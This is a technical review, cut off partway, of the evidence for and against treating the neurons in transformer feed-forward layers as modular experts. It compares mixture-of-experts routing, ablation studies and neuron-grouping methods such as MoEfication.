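# Neurons as fine-grained experts: the case for and against treating the units of dense feed-forward layers as modular specialists

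## What neurons, experts and modules are

A large language model is usually a transformer, a neural network that turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and revises that vector layer by layer until it can predict the next token. According to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, the feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Each of these layers consists of thousands of small units called neurons, and researchers disagree about what the neurons are. Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, described them as "fine-grained experts", borrowing the name from the much larger blocks that some models compute only for some tokens. Other researchers find the specialists in groups of neurons, or in directions that span many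 neurons. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use words such as "specialised" and "modular" to mean different things.

### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

The model keeps a running vector for each token, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's, while feed-forward layers work on each token's vector separately. Because layers only add to the vector, a later layer can remove an earlier layer's contribution only by adding its negative.

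The older form of feed-forward layer has two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Let x be the residual stream vector for one token. Neuron i has a row rᵢ in the first matrix and a row wᵢ in the second, and the layer's output is

y = Σᵢ ReLU(rᵢ · x) wᵢ + b

where b is a constant vector and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. (Models also rescale x before it enters the layer, a step that these formulas omit.) The dot product rᵢ · x measures how far x points in the direction rᵢ. ReLU turns the result into the neuron's activation, the activation scales the fixed vector wᵢ, and the layer adds up the scaled vectors. Geva and colleagues call rᵢ a key and wᵢ a value; "read vector" and "write vector" fit the picture of the residual stream better. In their illustration, one read vector matches text that describes a period of time and ends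 in "a", and the write vector that goes with it favours "while" as the next word.

The model that Geva and colleagues studied had 4,096 neurons in each of its 16 layers. For a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons had an activation above zero. Such a layer is called dense because it computes every neuron for every token, including those that turn out to be inactive. It computes them all because the dot product is the only way to find out whether a neuron is active.

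Most current models use a gated form, in which each neuron has two read vectors, a gate vector gᵢ and an up vector uᵢ:

aᵢ(x) = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

y = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) wᵢ

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Llama and OLMo use gated layers with Swish, and Gemma uses a close variant. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the same neuron adds its write vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. The neuron also responds to a combination of two directions, its gate and up vectors. In one of the paper's examples, the up and write vectors both represent the word *review*, and the gate vector represents the expectation that a verb comes next. This neuron reinforces whatever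 evidence for or against *review* is already in the stream, but mainly where a verb is expected. Because Swish is almost never exactly zero, a gated layer has no clear line between active and inactive neurons, so any count of active ones needs a threshold.

Lo and colleagues define a neuron in a gated layer as its gate, up and write vectors together. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) defines a neuron more narrowly, as one row of the first matrix and the non-linear function that follows, which leaves out the write vector. The wider definition is better for comparing neurons with experts, since an expert both responds to an input and contributes to the output.

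The neurons of a feed-forward layer are natural candidates for units of computation because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, so rotating the layer's hidden activations would change the result. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no such special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. The special status of neurons doesn't imply that each one has a job that a person could name.

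### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward layer with several, called experts, and computes only a few of them for each token. The idea is more than thirty years old. In its early versions each expert was an entire network, according to Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022), in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*. In a modern MoE layer a small learned map, the router, takes the dot product of the token's vector with one learned vector per expert. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights pₑ(x) that sum to one. The layer then computes the k experts with the largest weights and adds up their outputs:

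y = Σₑ pₑ(x) Eₑ(x), with e running over the k selected experts

Mixtral (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*) applies the softmax after selecting the experts, so the weights of the chosen experts sum to one. DeepSeekMoE (Dai, Deng and colleagues, 2024, *DeepSeekMoE*) instead applies the softmax to all the experts and then drops the low scorers. It also has shared experts, which bypass the router and process every token. Dai and colleagues added them to hold common knowledge, so that the routed experts would not each have to learn it.

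An expert in these models is itself a gated feed-forward layer, and so it is made of neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write the routed output as a double sum:

y = Σₑ pₑ(x) Σᵢ aₑᵢ(x) wₑᵢ

A neuron inside an expert therefore contributes its write vector, scaled by its own activation and by the router's weight for that expert. The contribution is zero if the router doesn't select the expert. The outer sum over experts has the same form as the inner sum over neurons, and the single-neuron view starts from this similarity.

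The two sums differ in when the selection happens. A router chooses which experts to use before the layer computes any of them, so the model can skip the rest. A dense layer has to compute a neuron's activation to determine whether the neuron is inactive. Fedus and colleagues add that routing in blocks is also practical, because current hardware processes whole matrices efficiently but irregularly scattered single weights inefficiently.

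Three related models give an idea of the sizes. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a dense model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Mixtral has the same overall architecture, but replaces each feed-forward layer with eight experts, each as wide as a full Mistral feed-forward layer. The 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeekMoE has a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions and much narrower experts.

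| Model | Experts per layer | Neurons per expert | Experts computed per token | Neurons computed per token, in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | none (dense layer of 14,336 neurons) | – | – | 14,336 of 14,336 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 14,336 | 2 | 28,672 of 114,688 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 64 routed, 2 shared | 1,408 | 6 routed, 2 shared | 11,264 of 92,928 |

Mixtral has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token, while DeepSeekMoE has 16.4 billion and uses about 2.8 billion. Routing sparsity is the share of routed experts active per token, which is a quarter in Mixtral and about 9% in DeepSeekMoE; a smaller share means sparser routing. Granularity is how finely a fixed budget of neurons is divided into experts. The neurons in a routed expert are switched on or off together, and each routed expert has 14,336 neurons in Mixtral and 1,408 in DeepSeekMoE. Treating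 a single neuron as an expert shrinks the unit by those factors.

### Features, superposition and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. A feature often corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the feature. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. In superposition, a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by using overlapping directions. If networks do this, we would expect to see polysemantic neurons.

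A sparse autoencoder is a model trained separately to express a set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. These features need not correspond to neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) note as a limitation that the training rewards reconstructing activations faithfully, which is different from capturing the computation that produced them.

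Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero, or with its average, to see what the model loses. Removing almost any part of a model does some damage, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares each ablation with the removal of a random set of the same size and kind. The replacement value also matters, because a zero or an average can put the network into a state it never reaches on ordinary text.

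### Selective, causal, modular

"This neuron is specialised" can mean that the neuron is selective, responding to some inputs far more than to others. It can mean that the neuron matters causally for one function, so that removing it harms that function and spares the rest. Or it can mean that the neuron is a module, a part that does an identifiable job and can be removed, changed or reused with little effect on other jobs. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next.

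Two 2018 papers on image classifiers show that whether a unit's selectivity predicts its causal role can depend on how that role is measured. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports ablations of single units that varied in class selectivity, meaning preference for one category of image. Selective units were no more important than the others, and in networks trained on one common set of images, selectivity was negatively correlated with importance (−0.428). *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objects to this measure of importance, because removing one unit may barely change overall accuracy yet greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes. Selectivity predicts that narrower damage reasonably well. A test of whether a selective unit matters therefore has to examine the function for which it is selective.

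Units can carry information relevant to a task without being necessary for it. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) tested a small classifier that reads a language model's activations and judges whether a machine wrote the text. The researchers replaced the activations of between 53 and 92 units that carried the relevant information with averages. For text by GPT-4, this lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points from 98.8%, compared with 0.01 points for random units. Results were similarly negative for four of the five other text generators, because thousands of the remaining units carried the same information. The experiment measured only the effect on the classifier, so it doesn't show what the units do for the language model itself.

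*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) contains a more favourable result about neurons that respond to one sense of an ambiguous word such as *match* or *light*. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating these neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as ablating comparable groups of neurons. In GPT-2, ablation mainly damaged predictions on sentences that used the matching sense. But the effects were small in absolute terms, and in models of 12 to 13 billion parameters the ratio dropped to between 1.2 and 2.1.

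A unit can be causally important for a task without being specific to it, because it may matter for every task. Li and Subramani tested for specificity in five models on six tasks, using sets of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. Ablating a task's own set usually lowered accuracy, but only by 0.7 points more than ablating the sets for other tasks. With a different method of choosing the sets, the difference was 5.4 points. Sets of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks.

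A neuron can also have a role that ablating it alone does not reveal. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that together make words beginning with a vowel more likely after the article *an*. Removing any one of them has almost no effect because the others compensate, but removing several at once disrupts the prediction.

The claim about modules is the most demanding. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect. On average, two tasks shared 12.9% of these neurons if they came from the same domain and 3.0% if they came from different domains. Disabling one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 points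 on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

This is good evidence that different domains depend on largely different neurons, and that one can remove a set without much harm elsewhere. But one also expects to be able to alter a module or reuse it in another setting, and overlap and ablation do not measure either. The result also does not transfer to single neurons. In a model the size of Mistral 7B, 0.1% of the neurons would be about 460. A single neuron adds its write vector to a stream from which every later layer takes its input, so changing the neuron to alter one function may well disturb others. A routed expert, by contrast, has explicit boundaries and an engineer can delete it cleanly, but the boundaries alone do not give it an identifiable job.

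### Where the three views part

Lo and colleagues express the single-neuron view, that each neuron is a tiny expert. The group view holds that the specialist is a set of neurons, possibly spread over several layers, that the model uses together on many inputs. The feature view holds that the real units are directions in activation space, which generally do not coincide with neurons. Gerstner and Schütze trace the feature view to a 2022 argument by Elhage and colleagues. They also mention a middle position, due to Gurnee and colleagues, that a feature is a combination of a few neurons and sometimes only one.

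All three views are compatible with the same formulas, but they differ on how much of a neuron's behaviour a single description can cover. The single-neuron view holds only if that share is large, whereas the feature view predicts that many neurons mix unrelated things. The views also predict different results from ablation. If single neurons are the specialists, removing one should do limited but visible harm to one function. If groups are the specialists, the harm may appear only when several members are removed together.

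Researchers also disagree about how many units it takes to account for a behaviour, and whether the same units recur across examples. The existing evidence on recurrence weakens the case for treating neurons as the units. When Li and Subramani listed the most important neurons for each example of a task, the neurons that appeared in at least half of the lists made up only about 4% of a typical list. Li and Subramani name superposition as one possible reason.

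## The case that each neuron is a small expert

The sum over neurons in any dense layer equals, term by term, the sum over experts in a mixture of experts where each expert has one neuron and every expert is used. This is true of all networks, including those with random weights, so it can't by itself show that neurons specialise. Evidence of specialisation has to come from studies of what individual neurons respond to, and from a correlation that Lo and colleagues found between the routers of MoE models and the neurons inside their experts.

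### The identity

Take the older, ReLU form of the layer. One can write ReLU as a switch times the number it receives. Let Gᵢ(x) be 1 when rᵢ · x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

y = Σᵢ Gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x) + b, with Eᵢ(x) = (rᵢ · x) wᵢ

Apart from the constant b, this has the same form as the MoE formula, Σₑ pₑ(x) Eₑ(x). The switch Gᵢ replaces the router's weight, and the expert Eᵢ is a small linear map that measures x along one direction and writes the result along another.

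In this version one read vector both sets the switch and feeds the expert. Gated layers separate the two roles, which makes the likeness closer. Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Neuron Experts*, regroup the gated formula as

y = Σᵢ Swish(gᵢ · x) Aᵢx, with Aᵢ = wᵢuᵢᵀ

The matrix Aᵢ takes the dot product of x with the up vector and multiplies the write vector by the result. The gate vector gᵢ has the same role as a whole expert's router vector, because its dot product with x sets how much the neuron contributes.

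*Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2023) partitions the neurons of a dense layer into groups of size G and treats each group as an expert. The layer's output then takes the form of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, a double sum over the experts and the neurons within each. If the router selects every group and gives each a weight of one, the output is the same as the dense layer's for any G. When G = 1, each neuron is an expert, and a few researchers have built working models of this kind.

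### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the layer has four ReLU neurons and no constant, and the input is x = (2, −1).

| Neuron | Read vector | Write vector | Dot product with x | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

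As a single layer, the four neurons output (2, 1). Suppose instead that neurons 1 and 2 form expert A, and neurons 3 and 4 form expert B, each expert with a router weight of one. Expert A outputs (2, 0), expert B outputs (0, 1), and the sum is again (2, 1). Four experts of one neuron each also give (2, 1).

The partition matters once the layer leaves out an expert. If the layer keeps only the expert with the longer output, the result is expert A's (2, 0), and neuron 3's contribution is lost. Half of the retained capacity is unused because neuron 2 is inactive. If each of the four neurons were its own expert, the layer could keep just neurons 1 and 3 and lose nothing. Pairing neurons 1 and 3 from the start would also work for this input, but not for every input. At x = (−1, 2), neurons 2, 3 and 4 are all active, so any choice of two neurons loses something.

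This is why small experts are attractive. But in the example, we had to compute all four dot products to know that we should keep neurons 1 and 3.

### Where the likeness ends

A dense layer must compute its neurons before choosing among them, and Csordás and colleagues work out how this limits the computation it can save. If a ReLU layer keeps only its K largest activations, it can skip most of the second matrix but none of the first, so it saves less than half of the computation. A gated layer could in principle save up to two thirds, because the gate product alone is enough to rank the neurons and all three matrices are the same size. An MoE router avoids the problem because it computes only a few scores.

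Experts also compete to be selected. If the router selects two, a third can enter only by displacing one of them. When the softmax comes before the selection, raising one expert's score also lowers all the others, which, as Csordás and colleagues note, encourages collapse onto a few experts. In a dense layer, by contrast, one neuron's activation can rise without lowering any other's, and any number can be active at once. Several neurons can therefore do the same job, like the six that Shilov and colleagues found behind the word *an*.

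Developers usually have to stop a router from sending nearly all tokens to a few experts. They commonly add a term to the training loss proportional to Σₑ fₑPₑ, where fₑ is the share of tokens that expert e receives and Pₑ is its average router weight. Ordinary training of a dense layer includes no similar term for neurons, so a neuron may be active on almost every token or on almost none. This arguably favours the neuron as a specialist, because it can respond only to something rare. If a router balances the load across eight experts and sends each token to two of them, each expert has to process a quarter of all tokens, so it can hardly specialise in anything rare.

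The most serious difference is that a neuron can only add or subtract some amount of its one write vector, so its outputs for two inputs within its specialty can differ only in size and sign. A routed expert can also change the direction of its output, because it combines many neurons. Each routed expert in DeepSeekMoE has 1,408 neurons and can combine up to 1,408 directions, in proportions that change with the input. An expert in the everyday sense has many answers within one subject, and by that standard a neuron is closer to a single entry in a reference book.

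How much selection occurs among neurons depends on the activation function and on what one counts. In a small ReLU model with 47 million parameters, Csordás and colleagues found that fewer than 200 of 2,053 neurons were active on average in every layer. Lo and colleagues studied neurons inside MoE experts and counted one as active if its value after the non-linear function had a magnitude above 0.001. On average, 99.6% of neurons were active in a Mixtral expert and 99.7% in a DeepSeekMoE expert; both models use Swish. In Grok-1, an MoE model from xAI that uses GeLU, only 25.3% were active. But an active neuron can still contribute very little. Cheng and colleagues ranked the neurons inside selected experts by the size of their gate values and removed the lowest. In three MoE models, removing up to 60% hardly affected performance, and keeping roughly the top 30% preserved most of it. So a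 minority of neurons accounts for most of the useful output on any one token, as the expert view requires. The view also requires that this minority change with the input in a way that corresponds to some subject or function.

### Neurons that detect concepts

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, called single units experts four years before Lo and colleagues did. They counted a unit as an expert on a concept if its response separates sentences that contain the concept from sentences that don't. For each concept, they collected between 100 and 1,000 sentences of each kind and recorded the unit's highest response in each sentence. They scored the unit by average precision, which reaches 1 when the unit responds more strongly to every sentence with the concept than to any sentence without it.

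The 1,641 concepts were dictionary senses of words. In RoBERTa-L, a model with 355 million parameters, the median concept in the main group had seven units with an average precision of at least 0.95, out of 221,184 candidates. Four ninths of the candidates were hidden units of feed-forward layers, which are the neurons discussed here. The rest were units in attention layers and at the outputs of feed-forward layers. In the largest GPT-2 model in the study, the hidden units detected about 3.5 times as many concepts as the units at the input of attention layers, and over ten times as many as the units at the output of either kind of layer.

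The score of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks because, for 1,344 of the concepts, the negative sentences did not contain the word. A unit that detected the word *chair* would pass such a test perfectly, whether the chair was a seat or a professorship. The other 297 concepts had a harder test, in which both sets of sentences contained the word but in different senses. In RoBERTa-L, almost every concept in the easier group had a unit that scored above 0.90, while many in the harder group had no unit that worked well, so many of the experts could be word detectors. Suau and colleagues suggest that telling senses apart may take a set of units.

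There is also some evidence that units respond to more than isolated words. Suau and colleagues took the top 1% of units for each concept and measured the overlap between concepts by dividing the number of shared units by the number in either set. The furniture sense of *chair* overlapped most with *table* (0.46) and *bed* (0.36), and the professorship sense with *fellow* and *director*. This supports the idea that units track meaning more than the idea that each has its own subject, because related concepts share many of their best detectors.

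To test whether the units also affect what a model writes, the researchers fixed the top units for a concept at the level they typically reach when the concept is present, then had GPT-2 continue "Once upon a time". For *bird*, forcing 40 units had no visible effect, and with 60 the text mentioned house sparrows. With 200 units, or 0.048% of the total, the text degenerated into repetitions of the word *bird*. The researchers gave sample sentences but no measured success rate, and the concept appeared only when dozens of units were forced. *Self-Conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, by Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, developed the technique into a general way of steering text. *ExpertLens* used the same method to find units for concepts such as *cat*, and reports that the resulting representations are stable across models and close to those inferred from human behaviour.

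Suau and colleagues also found that models with more expert units did better on standard language benchmarks, with an average r² of 0.833. I would put little weight on this result if it stood alone, because they chose the threshold for counting a concept as learned so as to maximise the correlation, and most of the comparisons covered only five models.

### Neurons as memories

Geva and colleagues started with neurons and looked for whatever made them respond, instead of testing them against a list of concepts. They treated the feed-forward layer as a memory, an idea older than their paper, and their contribution was to examine what the memories held. Csordás and colleagues trace the idea to an appendix by the inventors of the transformer, while Geva and colleagues credit work by Sukhbaatar and others, in which a softmax makes the memories compete.

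"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" sampled ten neurons from each layer of a language model and searched the training text for the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65% and 80% of the passages. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", one in the sixth to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the last to passages about television shows. The patterns mostly concerned wording in layers 1 to 9 and topic in layers 10 to 16. In a separate test on 1,600 neurons, deleting the last word of a passage changed the activation less in the upper layers, which fits this division.

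The finding that every sampled neuron had a recognisable pattern is probably the best-known support for the single-neuron view. But it is based only on the 25 passages that activated each neuron most strongly. The average neuron is active on a large share of all text, and these passages reveal little about the rest of its activity. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron is also ambiguous, because it counts related and unrelated patterns alike. Some are variants of one theme, as with a neuron whose patterns were the word "press" and news about the press. Only one person annotated each neuron, so there is no measure of whether two people would have found the same patterns.

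An expert should also produce something suited to what it detects. Geva and colleagues converted each write vector into a ranking of possible next words and compared the top word with the word that actually followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in the lower layers, and the match rate rose only to 3.5% from layer 11 onward. That is still far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, and requiring an exact match on one word is a strict test. The researchers also note that the conversion may not work in the lower layers, because those layers may represent words differently. The result shows only a loose link between what a neuron detects and what it writes, and only in the upper layers.

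A single neuron doesn't usually determine the layer's output either. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top word was not the top word of any neuron's write vector. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns, while most predictions combine hundreds of neurons.

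### Routers and gate vectors

Lo and colleagues based their claim that "neurons act like fine-grained experts" on weights rather than on text. They reasoned that if router vectors and gate vectors serve analogous functions, the two may learn similar things.

To test this, they measured how similar each pair of experts in a layer was, first by their router vectors and then by their neurons. For the neurons, they averaged each expert's gate vectors and compared the averages. They then calculated how well one set of similarities predicted the other, and did the same with up vectors and write vectors. The table gives the mean R² over all layers, where 1 is perfect prediction.

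| Model | Gate vectors | Up vectors | Write vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grok-1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An earlier version of the paper by Lo and colleagues did not include Mixtral 8x22B, and none of its figures for up or write vectors exceeded 0.07. The contrast is slightly weaker in the published version because the gate figure for Mixtral 8x22B is only twice the others. Gate vectors still have the highest figure in all four models.

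The average R² for Grok-1 is misleading because squaring the correlation hides its sign. In DeepSeekMoE the correlation is positive in every layer, between 0.46 and 0.78. In Grok-1 it starts at 0.89 in the first layer, falls to −0.83 by layer 30, and is negative in 25 of the last 38 layers. About half of Grok-1's mean R² comes from layers with a negative correlation. In those layers, experts with similar router vectors tend to have dissimilar gate vectors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if routers and gates learned similar things. Estimates for single layers are also noisy in the models with eight experts, which have only 28 pairs to compare.

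Averaging is a larger difficulty because it hides the individual neurons that the test is supposed to examine. Suppose one expert has two neurons with gate vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has two neurons that both have (0.5, 0.5). The averages are identical, though no neuron in one expert matches any neuron in the other. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that averaging can distort such comparisons. They measured whether an expert's neurons point, on average, in a direction related to its router vector, which could be true even if none of those neurons is a specialist.

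Averaging also makes the up and write vectors a poor control. Reversing the signs of both a neuron's up vector and its write vector leaves its output unchanged, so the signs are arbitrary, and an average over many neurons can be near zero even if the vectors have a lot in common. The sign of a gate vector does matter, because Swish treats positive and negative inputs differently. The gap in the table may therefore partly reflect this effect of averaging rather than a special relationship between routers and gates.

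*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) offers a different explanation for the correlation. When a router sends a token with vector x to an expert, training changes the expert's router vector, and every gate and up vector in that expert, by some multiple of x. Over many tokens, these vectors accumulate different weighted sums of the same inputs, so they come to resemble each other whether or not the neurons act like experts.

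Their measurements support this account. In three MoE models, the router's score for a selected expert tended to be higher when the dot products between the token's vector and the expert's gate vectors were larger in overall size, and the same was true for the up vectors. Overall size ignores signs, which may be why the up vectors show a relationship here and almost none in the averages of Lo and colleagues, although the two studies used different models. Ahrac and colleagues also removed the router's direction from the input of selected experts in OLMoE, an openly documented MoE model, while keeping the choice of experts fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this did between 1.6 and 54 times as much damage as removing a typical comparison direction. The experts therefore use the information that the router uses, but this links routing to their computation only at the level of the whole expert.

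Zhou and colleagues provide more direct evidence about neurons. They scored each neuron in six MoE models by the size of its contribution to the output, using texts from domains including mathematics, medicine and code, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Some of that agreement is due to the router, which tends to send similar texts to the same experts. They therefore calculated the overlap expected if each expert supplied the same number of neurons, chosen at random. The real overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher. Neurons within the same expert thus matter for different domains, and most neurons that clearly mattered more for a particular domain also did so on new text. However, a domain such as medicine is very broad, so this pattern falls well short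 of showing that a neuron has an identifiable function.

All of these neurons belong to MoE experts, but the single-neuron view is also supposed to hold for dense layers. The findings may not carry over, because *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found neurons in MoE experts to be markedly less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers. Lo and colleagues also studied a dense model, Mistral 7B, but it has no router to compare its gate vectors with.

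## The case that the specialists are groups of neurons

A dense layer has no router, but researchers can add one after training. They sort the layer's neurons into groups, train a small network to predict which groups matter for each token, and skip the rest. If the model still works, the layer might already have been a mixture of experts. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the model works when the neurons are grouped at random.

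### From a dense layer to a set of experts

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) reported in *MoEfication* that 90% of inputs to a fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 700 million parameters and ReLU neurons, activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. Most of the layer's computation therefore produced zeros. If neurons that tend to be active together were in the same group, a few groups could cover all the active neurons for a given token, and the model could skip the other groups.

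To find such groups, the researchers ran the model on its training examples and gave each pair of neurons, n and m, a score:

c(n, m) = Σₓ aₙ(x) aₘ(x)

Here a is a neuron's activation after ReLU, and the sum runs over the inputs x. An input adds to the score only if both neurons are active on it, and it adds more if they are strongly active. The scores become the weights of the links in a graph where each neuron is a node and every pair is linked. A standard algorithm then divides the graph into equal parts, keeping the total weight of the links between parts low. It merges strongly linked neurons into larger nodes, repeatedly splits the simplified graph in two, and then swaps neurons across the boundaries where that improves the result.

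Each group has 32 neurons, so the 4,096 neurons of a T5-Large layer form 128 groups. This size is a compromise, because smaller groups would give the router more to score and larger ones would make the model compute more inactive neurons.

Grouping alone does not change the output, so errors arise only when the layer skips groups. The router is a small two-layer network that takes the token's vector and predicts the total activation in each group. The feed-forward layer then computes only the groups with the highest predictions. Training each layer's router took several minutes on a single GPU.

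The researchers compared these co-activation groups with random groups and with groups of neurons that have similar read vectors. They also tried an ideal router, which ranks the groups by their true total activation. This saves no computation, but it let them separate errors caused by the grouping from errors caused by a router's bad predictions. The table shows the accuracy of T5-Large when it computes 20% of its neurons. In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive. In MNLI, it judges how one sentence bears logically on another. RACE is a multiple-choice reading test.

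| Groups | Router | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer | – | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Co-activation | trained | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Similar read vectors | trained | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Random | trained | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Co-activation | ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Similar read vectors | ideal | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Random | ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |

### Why random groups do so well

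With an ideal router, random groups come within 2.2 points of the full model on every task, even though they have no structure. A rough calculation shows why. On these tasks, 2.0% to 2.5% of T5-Large's neurons are active on average, so a random group of 32 contains at most 0.8 active neurons on average. At that rate, if the active neurons are scattered independently, about 45% of the groups contain none, and the fifth of the groups with the most active neurons contain more than half of the total. The ideal router also favours groups with large activations, so the active neurons it misses tend to be weak.

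Across models and tasks, Zhang, Lin and colleagues kept over 95% of the original performance with 10% to 30% of the feed-forward parameters. Given the results for random groups, this is mainly evidence that activations are sparse and that a small network can predict them. The evidence for groups is that co-activation groups outperform random ones, though modestly: by 1.3, 3.4 and 4.0 points on the three tasks with a trained router, and by 0.4, 1.8 and 0.8 with an ideal one. The advantage is more substantial as a share of the accuracy that random groups lose. With a trained router, co-activation groups recover about 62% of that loss, and the proportion is nearly the same on all three tasks.

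The difference between co-activation groups and random groups is larger with a much cruder router, which picks one neuron at random from each group and uses its read vector to represent the whole group. Accuracy on the three tasks was 85.3, 68.5 and 54.7 with co-activation groups, and 65.9, 36.3 and 29.2 with random groups. The last two figures are close to guessing, since MNLI has three possible answers and RACE has four. So one member's read vector in a co-activation group helps predict when the other members matter, which is arguably the study's best evidence for groups. Similarity between read vectors doesn't seem to be enough to produce the effect, because groups built on it scored only 70.6, 36.4 and 41.8.

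Still, neurons can be active together without doing the same job. One neuron might respond to French text and another to accented letters. They would often be active on the same tokens but have quite different write vectors, which the co-activation score ignores.

The groups are also used very unequally. In T5-Small, each layer was split into 64 groups and a fifth of them were selected for each input, so each group would handle 20% of inputs if use were even. On SST-2, the router selected some groups for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%. In the last encoder layer, the inputs sent to a rarely used group resembled each other much more than they resembled the inputs sent to other groups. For the most used groups, there was hardly any difference. If these groups are experts, some are generalists that handle most inputs, and only the rarely used ones look like specialists.

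### Do neurons with the same function share a group?

Some of the same researchers later tested directly whether the groups had particular functions. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) assembled 576 narrow functions, each framed as a yes-or-no question. Of these, 529 were semantic and involved identifying which of two senses a word has in a sentence. Another 39 concerned knowledge, and each involved judging whether statements about one kind of relation were true. The remaining eight came from standard language tasks such as judging sentiment or grammar.

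They scored every neuron on every function by average precision, as Suau and colleagues had done for concepts. An uninformative neuron scores 0.5. Because a neuron can also be informative by staying inactive, they scored the negative of its response too and kept the better result.

For each function, they then took the best 1% of neurons in each layer. In the trained models, functions of the same kind shared more of these neurons than functions of different kinds. In networks with random weights, any two functions shared about 1%, as expected by chance. The kinds were not completely separate in the trained models, however, since knowledge and task functions also shared many more neurons than chance would produce.

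The researchers next divided each layer of T5 into 16 co-activation groups. They called a group functional for knowledge, for example, if it contained more of the best neurons for knowledge functions than random placement would explain (p < 0.001). They applied the same test to the experts of Switch Transformer, an MoE model with 16 experts per layer that sends each token to one of them. The table shows the share of groups that were functional. The number in brackets is the concentration, which is how densely the best neurons are packed into functional groups compared with an even spread.

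| Model | Groups | Semantic | Knowledge | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | random | 25.2% (1.20) | 6.1% (1.03) | 0.7% (0.22) |
| T5 | co-activation | 33.8% (2.00) | 21.4% (2.69) | 12.0% (3.28) |
| Switch Transformer | random | 22.6% (1.04) | 5.2% (0.65) | 0.3% (0.07) |
| Switch Transformer | its own experts | 35.4% (1.49) | 26.0% (1.56) | 21.9% (1.60) |

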